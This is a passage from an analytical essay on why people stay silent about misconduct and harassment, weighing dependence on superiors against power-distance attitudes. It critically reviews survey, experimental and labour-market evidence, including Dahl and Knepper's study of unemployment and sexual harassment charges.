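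Authorship also differs in who commits the offence. Senior researchers often decide whose names go on a paper, so a junior researcher who objects is challenging the boss. Listing authors who contributed too little is also common enough to look normal. *The ‘shades of grey’ in research integrity*, a survey of 1,573 researchers in Portugal, found that it was among the practices they most often admitted to, and that they did not think such practices serious. Integrity committees often work out what is acceptable by ruling on cases, so the rules stay vague when nobody reports.

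### Bullying by academic superiors

Bullying, unlike most research misconduct, has a target, and the offender is often the target's boss. For *STEM the bullying*, Moss and Mahmoudi (2021) surveyed 2,006 people between November 2019 and July 2021, recruiting partly through advertisements in *Science* and *Nature* and through the American Chemical Society. They defined academic bullying as sustained hostile behaviour by an academic superior. Most targets had been graduate students (41 percent) or postdocs (28 percent), and 56 percent of targets named a principal investigator as the bully.

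Only 29 percent of targets reported the bullying to their institution. Another 37 percent turned to friends or family for support, and 27 percent simply did not report it. The categories appear to be mutually exclusive, so the 29 percent might leave out people who both sought support and complained. Of the people who had witnessed bullying, 11 percent reported it.

Fear of retaliation was the main reason for silence, given by 61 percent of targets. The bullies had the means to retaliate. About half of the targets said that the bully had cancelled their position or threatened to, 48 percent had received an unfair recommendation, and 43 percent had lost funding or been threatened with its loss. In the reporting rule, these harms are part of L, the loss if retaliation occurs. Some leave little trace. Times Higher Education's *‘Subtle but persistent’ power abuse in academia ‘evades sanction’*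 lists refusing to write a reference among the subtle forms of abuse that can end a junior researcher's career.

Of the targets who reported, 8 percent called the outcome fair and unbiased, 58 percent called it unfair and biased, and 34 percent chose "other". Moss and Mahmoudi also coded 388 written accounts of outcomes, some of which mentioned more than one outcome. Nothing had happened in 41 percent of the accounts, there was retaliation in 34 percent, the target had left the laboratory, the institution or the field in 25 percent, and the institution had supported the target in 13 percent.

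### How far the bullying figures can be trusted

In Moss and Mahmoudi's survey, 84 percent of participants had been targets of bullying, compared with the 25 to 33 percent typically found in other academic studies they cite. They acknowledge that people with experience of bullying were more likely to respond. Both are directors of a non-profit that campaigns against academic bullying, which one of them co-founded, so the survey may also have attracted people who already shared that concern.

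The 8 percent figure is the least reliable. If half of all complaints ended fairly, but people who felt badly treated were ten times as likely to answer an advertisement about bullying, only 9 percent of the complainants who answered would describe a fair outcome. The effect of self-selection on the 29 percent reporting rate is harder to predict. People who volunteer for such a survey may be more willing than others to complain, but an anonymous form may also attract people who have never told anyone.

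German surveys that were not advertised as being about bullying allow a rough check on Moss and Mahmoudi's figures. Elephant in the Lab's *Manifestations of power abuse in academia and how to prevent them* reports that 10 to 13 percent of doctoral researchers in these surveys said a superior had bullied them at least once. A third of those had reported it to an official body, and about a quarter of those who reported were satisfied with how it was resolved. Moss and Mahmoudi found a similar reporting rate (29 percent), but a far higher prevalence of bullying (84 percent) and lower satisfaction (8 percent). Self-selection seems to have distorted their prevalence and satisfaction figures much more than their reporting rate.

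The people who complained reported all of these outcomes. In *Leadership, Cooperation and Conflicts in Physics*, Reimer, Burkert and colleagues (2026) surveyed research leaders in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. About 12 percent had faced a complaint, and only about half of those leaders said anyone had made a constructive attempt to find a fair solution. In many cases the institution had not heard everyone involved, or had not explained which rule the leader had allegedly broken. A poor procedure can fail both the person who complains and the person accused, so improving it need not favour either.

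### Doctoral researchers since 2025

*Nature*'s 2025 survey of doctoral students drew 3,785 respondents in 107 countries, according to *Charting the STEM PhD student landscape* (Powell, 2025). Three-quarters of them were at least moderately satisfied with their PhD, so the sample was not mainly people with a grievance. Even so, a *Nature* editorial (2025) reported that about 43 percent had experienced discrimination or harassment, most commonly bullying or general mistreatment, and that students named their supervisor as the perpetrator in around four in ten bullying cases.

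Only 28 percent felt able to report such behaviour without fear of reprisal. The editorial does not make clear whether this is 28 percent of everyone who had been harassed, of those who had been bullied, or of those bullied by a supervisor. The figure also isn't a reporting rate, since some people report despite their fear.

Official Dutch statistics give a somewhat lower overall figure than the 43 percent, though the questions differed. Statistics Netherlands' *More than two in five PhD graduates work as doctors*, which draws on a 2025 survey, reports that 35 percent of people who had finished a PhD in the previous ten years had encountered inappropriate behaviour during it. Bullying affected 14 percent of the men and 21 percent of the women. The figures cover only graduates, so they leave out anyone who gave up a doctorate because of bullying.

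Neither survey gives a reporting rate, but a recent one from a small medical speciality does. *Experiences of bullying and harassment, including sexual harassment, amongst ENT trainees* covers doctors in the UK training in ear, nose and throat surgery. Many respondents had experienced or witnessed bullying or harassment, but 5 percent or fewer had reported it. Forty percent did not feel safe raising concerns, mainly because they feared repercussions or being seen as difficult, or expected no action. These trainees are not researchers, but their careers also depend on a small circle of seniors. The response rate was high, at 54 percent, which makes these figures more trustworthy than most others in this section.

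### Students, professors and the factor of 1.6

None of the surveys so far compares how often people report different kinds of offender. Aguilar and Baek tried to in *Sexual harassment in academe is underreported* (*PLOS ONE*, 2020). They analysed 2,343 accounts of sexual harassment that Karen Kelsky, a consultant to academic job seekers, had collected through an open online form shared on social media from late 2017. The paper is often cited for the claim that students are 1.6 times as likely to stay silent when the offender is a professor.

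The factor of 1.6 compares student respondents with faculty and staff respondents, regardless of who harassed them. Separately, respondents of all kinds were about 1.5 times as likely not to report a faculty member as someone who was not faculty. Aguilar and Baek did not test whether the offender's rank mattered more to students than to others, but they cite a 1998 study by Shepela and Levesque, which found that undergraduates reported faculty members less often than they reported fellow students.

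Both factors are odds ratios, which exaggerate differences in probability when silence is common. The text gives 1.6 for students, but the table of results gives 1.47. If 30 percent of faculty and staff stayed silent, an odds ratio of 1.47 would mean about 39 percent of students did, which is 1.3 times the share of faculty and staff.

The measure of non-reporting is also weak. Aguilar and Baek inferred whether people had reported from what they wrote about their institution's response. They put 37 percent in the category "did not report", but another 34 percent described no institutional response, and some of those may not have reported either. Two coders agreed on only 64 percent of a sample of answers.

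The same analysis compares advisors with other professors, which the National Academies' evidence did not, and so tests whether people are less likely to report a harasser they depend on. After accounting for whether the offender was a faculty member, Aguilar and Baek found that it made almost no difference to reporting if the offender was the respondent's advisor or mentor (an odds ratio of 0.97). The estimate's range of uncertainty runs from 0.68 to 1.37, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. Harassment by an advisor may also be harder to escape, which could push some targets to report and so hide the effect of their dependence.

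### Dependence, or something else that comes with rank

Professors depend less on others than doctoral students do. They also know the procedures better, see different offences, and often have a duty to act, for example when they find copied text in a thesis they are examining.

The type of offence alone could produce most of the gap that Horbach and colleagues found between professors and their juniors. Suppose that researchers of every rank reported 63 percent of the plagiarism and 33 percent of the disputed authorship they saw, but that professors saw only plagiarism and everyone else saw only disputed authorship. Professors would then report nearly twice as often as their juniors, much as they did in the survey, even though rank had no effect. The real mix is surely less extreme, but Horbach and colleagues did not break down offences by the rank of the witness or the offender. Their open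 questions also did not ask when the case took place, so a professor may have been describing something they saw as a student.

Measured exposure also depends on the period a survey asks about. In a 2019 survey of astronomers who photograph planets around other stars, 56 percent of postdocs and 21 percent of doctoral students had ever experienced inappropriate behaviour. When a later survey asked only about a limited period, doctoral students were among the most affected, at 28 percent. *A socio-demographic study of the exoplanet direct imaging community II* (2025) suggests that students looked safer in the earlier survey because their careers had been shorter.

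The figures on contracts are somewhat better evidence that dependence discourages reporting. If all the doctoral students, teaching assistants and postdocs who answered Horbach and colleagues' open questions were on temporary contracts, the published percentages imply that about 20 staff at higher ranks were too, and that only about two of them reported, compared with 59 percent of permanent staff at those ranks. An assistant professor on a temporary contract probably knows the procedures about as well as a permanent colleague does, but needs someone to renew the contract. This is only a hint because the group is so small, and temporary staff may also be younger and witness different things.

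The written answers are consistent with this, since many people named a boss or supervisor as the reason they stayed silent. The answers are evidence of what people feared, but they may overstate how often fear kept people from reporting. It is easier to admit fearing a powerful professor than not caring enough to act, even in an anonymous answer.

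## Experiments and cross-country studies on challenging a superior

People may also stay silent, even when they have little to lose, because they believe juniors should not challenge their superiors. This belief is part of power distance, a concept the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures. Power distance is the extent to which the less powerful members of a country's organisations and institutions expect and accept that power is distributed unequally. People can expect this inequality without accepting it, as when a junior doctor expects a consultant to overrule her but thinks it wrong.

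Hofstede's scores describe countries, and an individual's attitude can be far from the national average. Lee, Seo and MacPhee (2025), in *Individual and unit-level predictors of promotive voice in nursing*, measured acceptance of unequal power among 1,255 hospital nurses in South Korea. They describe East Asian workplaces as hierarchies based largely on age and length of service, yet the nurses averaged only 2.16 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means full acceptance. Some may have given the answer that sounded more modern, but it would still be unsafe to infer from a nurse's nationality that she believes in deference.

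### Deference without dependence, and the reverse

Dependence is about what a person needs from someone else, and power distance is about what they believe about authority. For example, an accountant who learned as a child never to contradict a boss sees her director claim family meals as business expenses. She has two job offers, so he could do her little harm, but she says nothing because she thinks his expenses are not hers to question.

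A doctoral student in a small field may have no such respect for authority. He may make fun of his supervisor to his friends and think professors have far too much power. But he needs her reference for every job he might apply for, so he also says nothing when she adds her name to a paper she did not work on.

In the reporting rule, dependence mainly raises L, the loss if retaliation comes. Deference could raise c, the burden of the process, because contradicting a superior feels wrong or distressing. With the earlier invented numbers (p = 0.4, B = 10, q = 0.5), pB is 4 for both people.

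| Person | L | c | qL + c | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferential accountant | 4 | 3 | 5 | Stays silent |
| Irreverent student | 12 | 1 | 7 | Stays silent |
| The student with better outside options | 4 | 1 | 3 | Reports |
| The accountant with less deference | 4 | 1 | 3 | Reports |

Better job prospects would lead the student to report, but the accountant already has good prospects. A confidential channel might help the accountant if she dreads the confrontation, but it would not help if she thinks she has no right to judge a director.

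### An unethical request in Amsterdam

In an experiment published in 2012, Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange gave students at the VU University in Amsterdam the chance to obey, refuse or report an unethical request. The students took part for €7 or course credit. The researchers excluded 11 who had become suspicious, which left 149.

A stern, formally dressed experimenter first asked each participant to name a few fellow students. He then described an earlier experiment in Rome, in which six people were isolated, unable to see or hear anything. All six panicked and some hallucinated. Two asked to stop, but the researchers carried on. He said he now wanted to repeat the experiment on students, whose brains might be more sensitive. He asked the participant to write a statement persuading the students they had named to take part, and hinted at more paid work of this kind later.

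The experimenter also said that a university research committee was still deciding whether to approve the study and wanted feedback from students. He left the participant alone for three minutes, then led them to a second room with a computer, the committee's forms and a mailbox. The statement had to include at least two of the words "exciting", "incredible", "great" and "superb", and could not mention the harmful effects. He then left for seven minutes, during which the participant could write the statement, decline, or report the study anonymously by ticking a box on a form and putting it in the mailbox. The researchers explained afterwards that the isolation study was fictitious.

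A separate group of 138 students read a detailed description of the situation and predicted what they and the average student at their university would do.

| Response | What participants did | Predictions for oneself | Predictions for the average student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied | 76.5% | 3.6% | 18.8% |
| Refused but did not report | 14.1% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
| Reported | 9.4% | 64.5% | 37.3% |

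Only 14 people reported the study, and nine of them had also written the statement, so they objected without confronting the experimenter. Including these nine, 123 of the 149 participants (83 percent) did what he asked.

Refusing did not usually lead to reporting. Most of the 21 who only refused had made up their minds in the first room. According to the experimenter, they then avoided conversation and eye contact and took little interest in their surroundings, so they may never have considered the forms. Similarly, a researcher who declines to falsify data for a colleague may feel they have done their part.

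The researchers also compared the three groups on six personality traits, including honesty, and found no significant differences. But they had so few reporters that they could have detected only large differences, and they thought a sample of more than 250 would have been more sensitive.

The participants had little reason to fear retaliation, because the experimenter did not control their degrees or careers and the form was anonymous. The form also took a minute to complete. The experiment shows that silence can be common even among people who depend little on the person they could report.

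The experiment does not show that power distance was the cause. The researchers did not measure participants' attitudes to authority, and the Netherlands scores fairly low on Hofstede's index. Some participants said they wrote the statement because that was the task. Others may have thought a report pointless because the committee already knew about the dangers and was reviewing the study. The experiment also had no comparison group that received the same request from someone without authority, such as a fellow student, so it can't separate the effect of authority from that of ordinary politeness.

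Compliance also varies greatly between experiments. In *Defying unjust authority*, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010) told participants to make increasingly hostile comments to another person whenever he failed a trial. Only 30 percent followed the commands, and most refused at some point. The 77 percent compliance rate in Amsterdam therefore applies to one situation and is not a general rate of obedience.

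### Surveys that ask what people would do

The share of students who predicted that they would report was nearly seven times the share who did. Women made the same kind of error when predicting how they would respond to sexist questions in a job interview. Overconfidence probably explains part of the gap, and attention may explain another part. A written description of the experiment draws attention to the forms and the mailbox, which someone busy with an awkward task could overlook. A questionnaire about misconduct may likewise remind people of a complaints office that they would not think of when faced with actual misconduct.

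The share of people who say they would report misconduct is therefore not an estimate of the reporting rate, even if it is divided by seven. Comparisons between groups may be wrong too. Suppose that 60 percent of both professors and doctoral students say they would report a colleague, but 40 percent of professors and 10 percent of students actually do. The survey would show no difference between the two groups, even though professors report four times as often.

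Asking people what others would do reduces the error, but the students' prediction for the average student was still four times the true figure. Asking what people did the last time they saw misconduct is better, although they may forget details or make their actions sound better than they were.

Much of the research on power distance and whistleblowing measures intentions rather than behaviour. *Power distance culture and whistleblowing intentions* (Puni and Hilton, 2020) found that people in organisations with high power distance were more likely to intend to report coworkers than leaders, while the reverse was true in organisations with low power distance. This is plausible, but the answers may reflect whom people think it proper to report rather than whom they would report in practice.

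### Speaking up in the United States and Colombia

Most studies of power distance cover speaking up about everyday matters at work, rather than about misconduct. Isabel Botero and Linn Van Dyne published one of the better-known studies in 2009, which the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Voice and Power Distance* summarises. They surveyed 109 people in the United States, to represent low power distance, and 138 in Colombia, to represent high power distance. They also asked people about the quality of their relationship with their supervisor, including loyalty, liking and a sense of obligation.

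In both countries, people spoke up more if they had lower power distance and a better relationship with their supervisor. In the United States, power distance made more difference among people who got on well with their supervisor. A good relationship seems to have encouraged people less if they accepted hierarchy.

Botero and Van Dyne found no significant interaction in Colombia, perhaps because communication there is less explicit, but the samples were too small to establish that the countries differ. With 138 people, even a simple correlation has a margin of error of about 0.17, and interactions are harder to detect. The same true effect could easily be statistically significant in one small sample and not in another.

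A good relationship with a supervisor makes it easier to suggest a new procedure, but it may make it harder to accuse the supervisor of misconduct such as harassment.

### Feeling powerless, and whether the boss listens

In a 2015 paper, Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan studied how much power people feel they have relative to others at work, using a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees in many industries. According to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up*, feeling powerless was a key factor in silence, but it mattered much less when employees saw their supervisor as open to input. The experiment is useful because surveys alone cannot show whether feeling powerless leads to silence or whether people who keep quiet come to feel powerless.

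A person's sense of power may reflect both dependence and power distance, but it is distinct from them. The irreverent student feels powerless because his supervisor controls his reference, while the accountant may feel powerless because she thinks her opinion should not count.

In the reporting rule, a supervisor's openness would raise people's estimates of p and lower their estimates of q. It would not change L, because an approachable professor can still write a bad reference. Openness to suggestions is also weak evidence of how someone would respond to an accusation, especially one against themselves.

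### Larger and more recent studies

If high power distance makes people afraid of their superiors, silence from fear should be more common in countries with high power distance. *International Differences in Employee Silence Motives* (Knoll, Götz and colleagues, 2021) tested a different prediction with 8,222 employees in 33 countries. The employees thought of situations in which colleagues or supervisors had done something wrong, inefficient, immoral or otherwise problematic, then rated how often they had stayed silent out of fear, out of resignation, to protect others, or for selfish reasons such as avoiding extra work.

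Knoll and colleagues found that silence from resignation and silence to protect others were both more common in countries with higher power distance, but silence from fear was not. When they included two other cultural characteristics in the analysis, only the link with resignation remained statistically significant. They explain the lack of a link with fear by suggesting that people who accept a hierarchy don't necessarily fear those at the top, and may even find the hierarchy reassuring.

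Knoll and colleagues used country scores from GLOBE, an international research programme on leadership and culture, whose questions on power distance are not directly about fear. Fear of raising issues with powerful people is central to Hofstede's measure of power distance, so a link between his scores and fearful silence would partly result from the measure itself.

The study included many employees, but its cultural comparisons rest on only 21 data points, because GLOBE scores were available for only 21 of the 35 national or language-group samples. The samples also did not represent their countries' workforces. Still, the results give reason to doubt national stereotypes. China, which researchers usually class as high in power distance, had low silence scores, while Canada had high ones.

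In the 2025 study of Korean nurses, an individual's attitude to hierarchy, or power distance, had very little to do with voice, meaning how often nurses said they suggested improvements. Power distance accounted for about half a percent of the variation in voice (a correlation of −0.07), and age accounted for about 11 percent. In an analysis of several factors together, a nurse who scored one point higher on the five-point power distance scale scored 0.08 points lower on the five-point voice scale, while a nurse ten years older scored 0.37 points higher. An inclusive manager and a climate that encouraged speaking up also predicted more voice.

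These results are hard to reconcile with the prominence that Botero and Van Dyne gave to power distance, but they do not show that hierarchy is unimportant. Lee and colleagues suggest that norms based on seniority may give older nurses more confidence to speak. A young nurse may think such norms absurd and still follow them because everyone else on the ward does, and a questionnaire about her own beliefs would not detect that influence.

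Culture may also affect whether formal channels work. *Breaking the silence culture*, a study of 421 units of one multinational company in 24 countries, found that where power distance was high, formal schemes for involving employees were associated with employees speaking up more only if they also perceived a strongly participative climate. A university in such a country could therefore open a complaints office and see little change if staff do not believe managers want to hear from them.

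Other research has not settled the question. *Leader‐subordinate congruence in power distance values and voice behavior* calls the earlier findings equivocal and proposes that the boss's values matter as well as the subordinate's. *A meta-analytic structural equation modeling analysis* (2026), on voice and leadership in Taiwanese organisations, repeats the expectation that people speak up less in cultures with high power distance, but leaves cross-country tests to future research.

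### Suggestions are not accusations

Most of these studies measured outcomes very different from formal reporting. Lee and colleagues counted only suggestions for improvement and deliberately left out warnings about harmful behaviour. Knoll and colleagues included immoral conduct but grouped it with inefficiency.

Research on whistleblowing points to some different obstacles, such as the need for evidence, which does not arise when someone proposes a new rota. The Psychologist, in its account of a 2012 study by Marcia Miceli and colleagues, suggests that employers should teach staff what counts as sufficient evidence, stop coworkers from dismissing concerns, and increase people's sense of leverage.

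The nurses in the nursing study also rated how much they themselves speak up. Employees who see themselves as independent-minded may both reject hierarchy on a questionnaire and overestimate how often they speak up. This would inflate the correlation between the two, so even the tiny correlation among the nurses may be too high. Ratings by colleagues would help measure suggestions, but not confidential complaints that colleagues never hear about.

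Patterns in national scores also may not hold for individuals. Knoll and colleagues give the example of assertiveness. An assertive person may speak up more than others, but a workplace full of assertive people may be intimidating and increase silence overall. Power distance could be similar. An irreverent student in a deferential laboratory faces different pressures from a deferential student in an irreverent one, and a country's score does not describe either student's situation.

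### Can research separate power distance from dependence?

None of these studies measured both people's attitudes to hierarchy and their outside options, and then observed whether they made a formal report. Lam and Xu came closer in a 2019 paper on silence that covered individual power distance and the imbalance of power between an employee and a boss, though such an imbalance is not the same as a lack of alternatives across a whole profession. According to Knoll and colleagues, Lam and Xu found no substantial link between power distance and silence from fear.

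Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested dependence more directly in *The Positive Effects of Employee AI Dependence on Voice Behavior*. Drawing on Emerson's theory, they proposed that employees who can get advice and feedback from an AI system need their boss less and so feel more powerful. In two experiments, 172 people in the United States and 165 in China imagined advising a lemonade business, either alone or with an algorithm's recommendations. Those with the algorithm reported a slightly greater sense of power towards their supervisor, scoring 3.49 against 3.28 on a five-point scale in the United States and 3.78 against 3.54 in China.

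The Chinese experiment and two later surveys, one in each country, also measured voice. In all three, the estimated effect of AI reliance on voice through this sense of power was only 0.04. The similar results suggest that dependence matters in both countries, but the experiments did not change how much anyone depended on their actual boss. Help from an algorithm may also simply have made people more confident in their recommendations.

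The American survey suggests that such alternatives have limits. Relying on AI was associated with a greater sense of power only among employees whose supervisors coached them a lot. Among those who received little coaching, it was associated with a lower sense of power. Liu and colleagues infer that AI strengthens an employee's position when it replaces something the boss provides. A doctoral student can get technical advice from an AI system, but not the reference that a hiring committee expects from the supervisor.

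On this evidence, power distance adds most to explaining silence when people have little to lose or are resigned rather than afraid. It seems to add little to explaining fear. Even the link with resignation may partly reflect dependence. Countries with high power distance may also have fewer jobs or weaker legal protection, which would give people good reason to expect nothing from speaking up.

A better test would compare doctoral students who have similar attitudes to authority but differ in whether their funding and references depend on their supervisor. Researchers would need to measure those attitudes before the students started, because a student who has spent three years needing a professor's approval may have learned to think that professors should not be questioned, a change Emerson called cost reduction. A study that measured attitudes only after those years, and then adjusted for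 them, would underestimate the effect of dependence.

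## What happened to harassment complaints when US workers had fewer alternatives

When unemployment rises, people have more to lose from being fired, whatever they believe about authority. Researchers can therefore use changes in the job market to study dependence on an employer without measuring anyone's attitudes. In *Why Is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, Gordon Dahl and Matthew Knepper used rises in unemployment and cuts in unemployment benefits to test whether workers report less harassment when the alternatives to their current job get worse. They circulated several drafts before the *American Economic Review* published the article in March 2026, and some figures changed between versions.

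The main data are sexual harassment charges, which are formal reports filed with the EEOC, the US employment discrimination agency. Workers usually have 180 days to file. The agency notifies the employer within 10 days, so complainants can rarely stay anonymous.

According to Dahl and Knepper's 2022 draft, at least 1 in 28 US workers say in anonymous surveys that they experienced sexual harassment at work in a given year, but only 1 in 11,000 file a charge. That is roughly 390 harassed workers for every charge. This ratio somewhat overstates underreporting, since some of the 390 will have complained to their employer instead, and others experienced conduct that was not illegal.

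Harassment charges fell by 37 percent between 2000 and 2015, while the share of cases involving retaliation rose from 52 to 72 percent. The draft suggests that employers may have become better at frightening people into silence. But *The Surprising Decline of Workplace Sexual Harassment Incidence* (Rosenfeld, 2024) found that harassment of women in the federal workforce fell by more than half between 1987 and 2016, so part of the fall in charges may reflect a real decline in harassment.

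### Selectivity as a measure of silence

Dahl and Knepper looked at the quality of the harassment charges people filed. Anonymous surveys could show how much harassment goes unreported, but they are too infrequent to follow the job market from month to month. The EEOC classes a charge as having merit if the employer settles, the worker withdraws it after receiving some benefit, or investigators find reasonable cause to believe it. About a quarter of sexual harassment charges meet this standard. If people with weaker cases stop filing, that share should rise, even though nobody can observe the missing cases. Dahl and Knepper call this an increase in selectivity.

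Their model assumes that each worker has a threshold and reports only harassment more severe than that. A worse job market raises the threshold, because losing the job would cost more. In the simple version from the 2022 draft, rewritten with the letters of the earlier reporting rule, a worker reports if

pG + (1 − q)ps > q(w − s − V)

where p and q are again the chances of success and retaliation (here, a firing), G is the compensation, s is the cost of enduring the harassment, w is the wage, and V is what the worker can expect if she loses the job. The left side is the expected gain, made up of compensation and, if she keeps her job, an end to the harassment. On the right is the expected loss. A worker who is fired loses her wage but also escapes the harassment, so s is subtracted. V depends on her chance of finding another job, what that job would pay, and the unemployment benefit she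 would get in the meantime.

Suppose w = 100, G = 20 and q = 0.5, and that V is 80 when jobs are plentiful and 60 when they are scarce. These numbers are invented.

| Harassment | s | p | Expected gain | Expected loss, jobs plentiful | Expected loss, jobs scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less severe | 12 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 4 | 14 |
| More severe | 16 | 0.5 | 14 | 2 | 12 |

In an example with 100 workers facing more severe harassment and 100 facing less severe harassment, all 200 report when jobs are plentiful, but only the first group reports when jobs are scarce. The number of charges therefore falls from 200 to 100 when jobs become scarce, and the share with merit rises from 35 percent (70 of 200) to 50 percent (50 of 100).

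In the published model, a worker first complains inside the firm and can then file a charge. If she loses her job after complaining, she has no job to protect, so the unemployment rate no longer affects whether she files a charge. It still affects which workers complain inside the firm.

### Google searches and charges

In the first of three tests, Dahl and Knepper used the number of Google searches for "sexual harassment in the workplace" as a rough measure of how much harassment occurred, since people can search without their employer finding out. In the 2022 draft, searches rose to 150 percent above their January 2004 level as unemployment peaked in the Great Recession, then fell as unemployment fell. A 1 percent rise in the unemployment rate went with a 1.22 percent rise in searches but only a 0.13 percent rise in charges.

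The draft overstates the result when it concludes that each additional percentage point of unemployment increases underreporting by 89 percent. The figure seems to come from dividing the gap between the two numbers by 1.22, which would mean that 89 percent of the increase in searches had no matching increase in charges.

Searches are also an uncertain measure of harassment. Managers, students and lawyers search too, and someone who fears losing her job may look up the rules about conduct she would previously have ignored. There were too few searches to compare states, so the test relies on a single national series dominated by one recession. The result is consistent with workers becoming less likely to report harassment, but it would not be convincing alone.

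### Local unemployment

Dahl and Knepper's second test compared the merit of complaints across places and industries as unemployment rose and fell. In the 2022 draft, which used unemployment by state and industry from 2000 to 2016, a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment increased the chance that a complaint had merit by 0.5 to 0.7 percent. The published version puts the state and industry estimate at 0.52 percent, but its main estimate, based on county unemployment from 1995 to 2016, is 0.29 percent.

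These estimates are percentages of a percentage, so the effect is small. US unemployment rose by 5.5 percentage points in the Great Recession. Based on the county estimate, a rise that large would increase the share of charges with merit from 25.5 to about 25.9 percent.

In the county data, unemployment had almost no effect on the merit of charges that did not involve harassment. This helps rule out the possibility that the EEOC simply becomes more generous in recessions. The state and industry data are weaker evidence against this, because the estimates for other kinds of charge (0.33 percent, and 0.48 percent for non-sexual harassment) are not far below the one for sexual harassment, though neither of these lower estimates is statistically significant.

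The size of the effect also depends heavily on the method. Using the unemployment rate instead of the number of unemployed people gives estimates between 0.7 and 3 percent. When Dahl and Knepper accounted for layoffs in each state and industry, the estimate fell to 0.23 percent and was no longer statistically significant. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but its exact size is too uncertain to base policy on.

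### North Carolina's benefit cut

The third test uses a policy that made unemployment more costly without making jobs scarcer. In July 2013, North Carolina cut its maximum weekly unemployment benefit from $535 to $350 and the maximum duration from 26 weeks to 20. This halved the most a person could receive from the state, from about $14,000 to $7,000. The cuts also made residents ineligible for a further 47 weeks of federal benefits. The state made the cuts because its unemployment fund was close to insolvency, a reason with no obvious connection to harassment.

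Dahl and Knepper compared North Carolina with Southern states that had not changed their benefits. In the published results, the share of newly unemployed people receiving benefits, 46 percent before the reform, fell by about 20 percentage points relative to those states. The share of sexual harassment charges with merit, previously 21.1 percent, rose by 6.7 percentage points relative to those states, a 32 percent increase. The margin of error for that rise is wide, from about 2 to 11 points.

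Only part of the estimated effect comes from a rise within North Carolina. According to the 2022 draft, 24.7 percent of the state's charges had merit after the reform, about 3.6 percentage points more than before. The rest comes from assuming that this share would otherwise have fallen as it did in the other states. North Carolina and the other states had moved in parallel before the reform, which supports the assumption. When Dahl and Knepper tested departures from it, the estimated effect stayed above zero until they allowed the underlying trend to change by about 5 percentage points from one period to the next.

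Six other states made smaller cuts, shortening unemployment benefits without lowering the weekly amount. Results for individual states were noisy, but the published estimate for all six together is a rise of roughly 2 to 7 percentage points in the share of complaints found to have merit. The effect was larger in the state with the deepest cut, as the model predicts.

North Carolina also cut income and corporate taxes soon afterwards. Dahl and Knepper argue that these tax cuts should have created jobs and so made people more willing to report. If so, the true effect of the benefit cut is larger than their estimate.

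A benefit cut in one state apparently had more than ten times the effect of the worst recession in decades, which is odd. The draft suggests that people value benefits more when unemployment is high, and unemployment was still around 9 percent in North Carolina when the state passed the reform. That may explain some of the difference, and so may chance, given the margin of error.

### Workplaces with male managers

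Large private employers must give the EEOC records of who works at each establishment, and Dahl and Knepper linked some of the charges to these records. In the 2022 draft, charges filed by women were more likely to have merit where more of the managers were men, even among workplaces with the same overall share of men. Women also filed more charges where more of the managers were men.

Unemployment had a larger effect on the merit of harassment charges where more managers were men. In the published results, raising the share of male managers by about 25 percentage points adds 0.33 percent to the effect of each point of unemployment on merit, which is about as large as the average effect. A higher share of men among all employees has a similar effect. Neither share makes much difference for other kinds of charge.

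The draft interprets this as fear of retaliation from male managers, which fits the idea that silence depends on who holds power. However, merit could also be higher because the harassment in these workplaces is worse, and the rise in charges per woman suggests there is at least more of it. In a parallel analysis of racial harassment, by contrast, unemployment raised the merit of charges by non-white workers less where more employees were white, which a theory about dominant groups in general would not predict.

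### Whether the harassment itself got worse

The share of complaints found to have merit could rise in a bad job market because offenders behave worse, even if workers don't become more reluctant to report. Dahl and Knepper have to assume that workers' outside options affect the severity of harassment only by changing workers' willingness to report.

Dahl and Knepper's model predicts that employers will tolerate worse harassment once they know that workers have become slower to complain. In the published appendix, Dahl and Knepper acknowledge that the data cannot show how much of the rise in complaints' merit comes from workers' higher threshold for complaining and how much from this worse behaviour. They count both as consequences of the higher threshold, and therefore as signs of underreporting.

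That last step does not always follow. In the invented example, offenders could become bolder when jobs are scarce, and all 200 workers would then face the more severe harassment.

| Situation | Less severe cases | More severe cases | Charges | Share with merit | Unreported cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs plentiful | 100 | 100 | 200 | 35% | 0 |
| Jobs scarce, same harassment | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 100 |
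| Jobs scarce, bolder offenders | 0 | 200 | 200 | 50% | 0 |

The share of complaints with merit rises to 50 percent in both of the bad job markets, but in the last row everyone reports. Workers in that row are still worse off, because they endure more before they have reason to complain. A rise in this share is therefore good evidence that poor job alternatives harm workers, but weaker evidence that a larger share of harassment goes unreported.

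The number of charges can help to distinguish the two, and in North Carolina it hardly changed. The published estimate is a fall of about 2 percent relative to other states, with a margin of error from a 16 percent fall to a 13 percent rise. The 2022 draft estimates that the reform prevented 307 charges, on top of the 778 that people filed, which would be a fall of 28 percent. If weaker charges disappeared on that scale, new ones must have replaced most of them. North Carolina therefore looks more like the last row of the table than the middle one.

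The unemployment results are better evidence that people stayed silent. The drafts had found slightly more charges when unemployment rose, but the published estimates mostly point to slightly fewer. For each percentage point rise in unemployment, charges fell by 4.75 percent among people who had suffered neither dismissal nor retaliation, and by only about 1 percent among people who had suffered either. This would be expected if fear of losing a job keeps people quiet, since those already dismissed have less to fear. But some people in the first group may have lost their jobs before they could file, which would have moved them into the second.

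Dahl and Knepper answer several other objections. Employers short of money in a recession might defend themselves less well, but a cut in public benefits should not affect their finances. Workers short of money might accept settlements more readily, and settlements count as merit, but the published results show that findings of reasonable cause also rose with unemployment, and by more than settlements did. Workers are also unlikely to complain in the hope of being fired and compensated, because the average payout is only about $6,000 whether or not there was retaliation.

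### Whether offenders choose people who will not tell

When workers are reluctant to complain, offenders may choose different targets as well as behave worse. Blackstone, Uggen and McLaughlin (2009), in *Legal Consciousness and Responses to Sexual Harassment*, looked for signs of this in a study that had followed young people from St Paul, Minnesota, since ninth grade in 1988. At age 25 or 26, about a quarter said they had experienced something at work that they considered sexual harassment. Of these 171 people, 34 percent had told a supervisor or a government agency.

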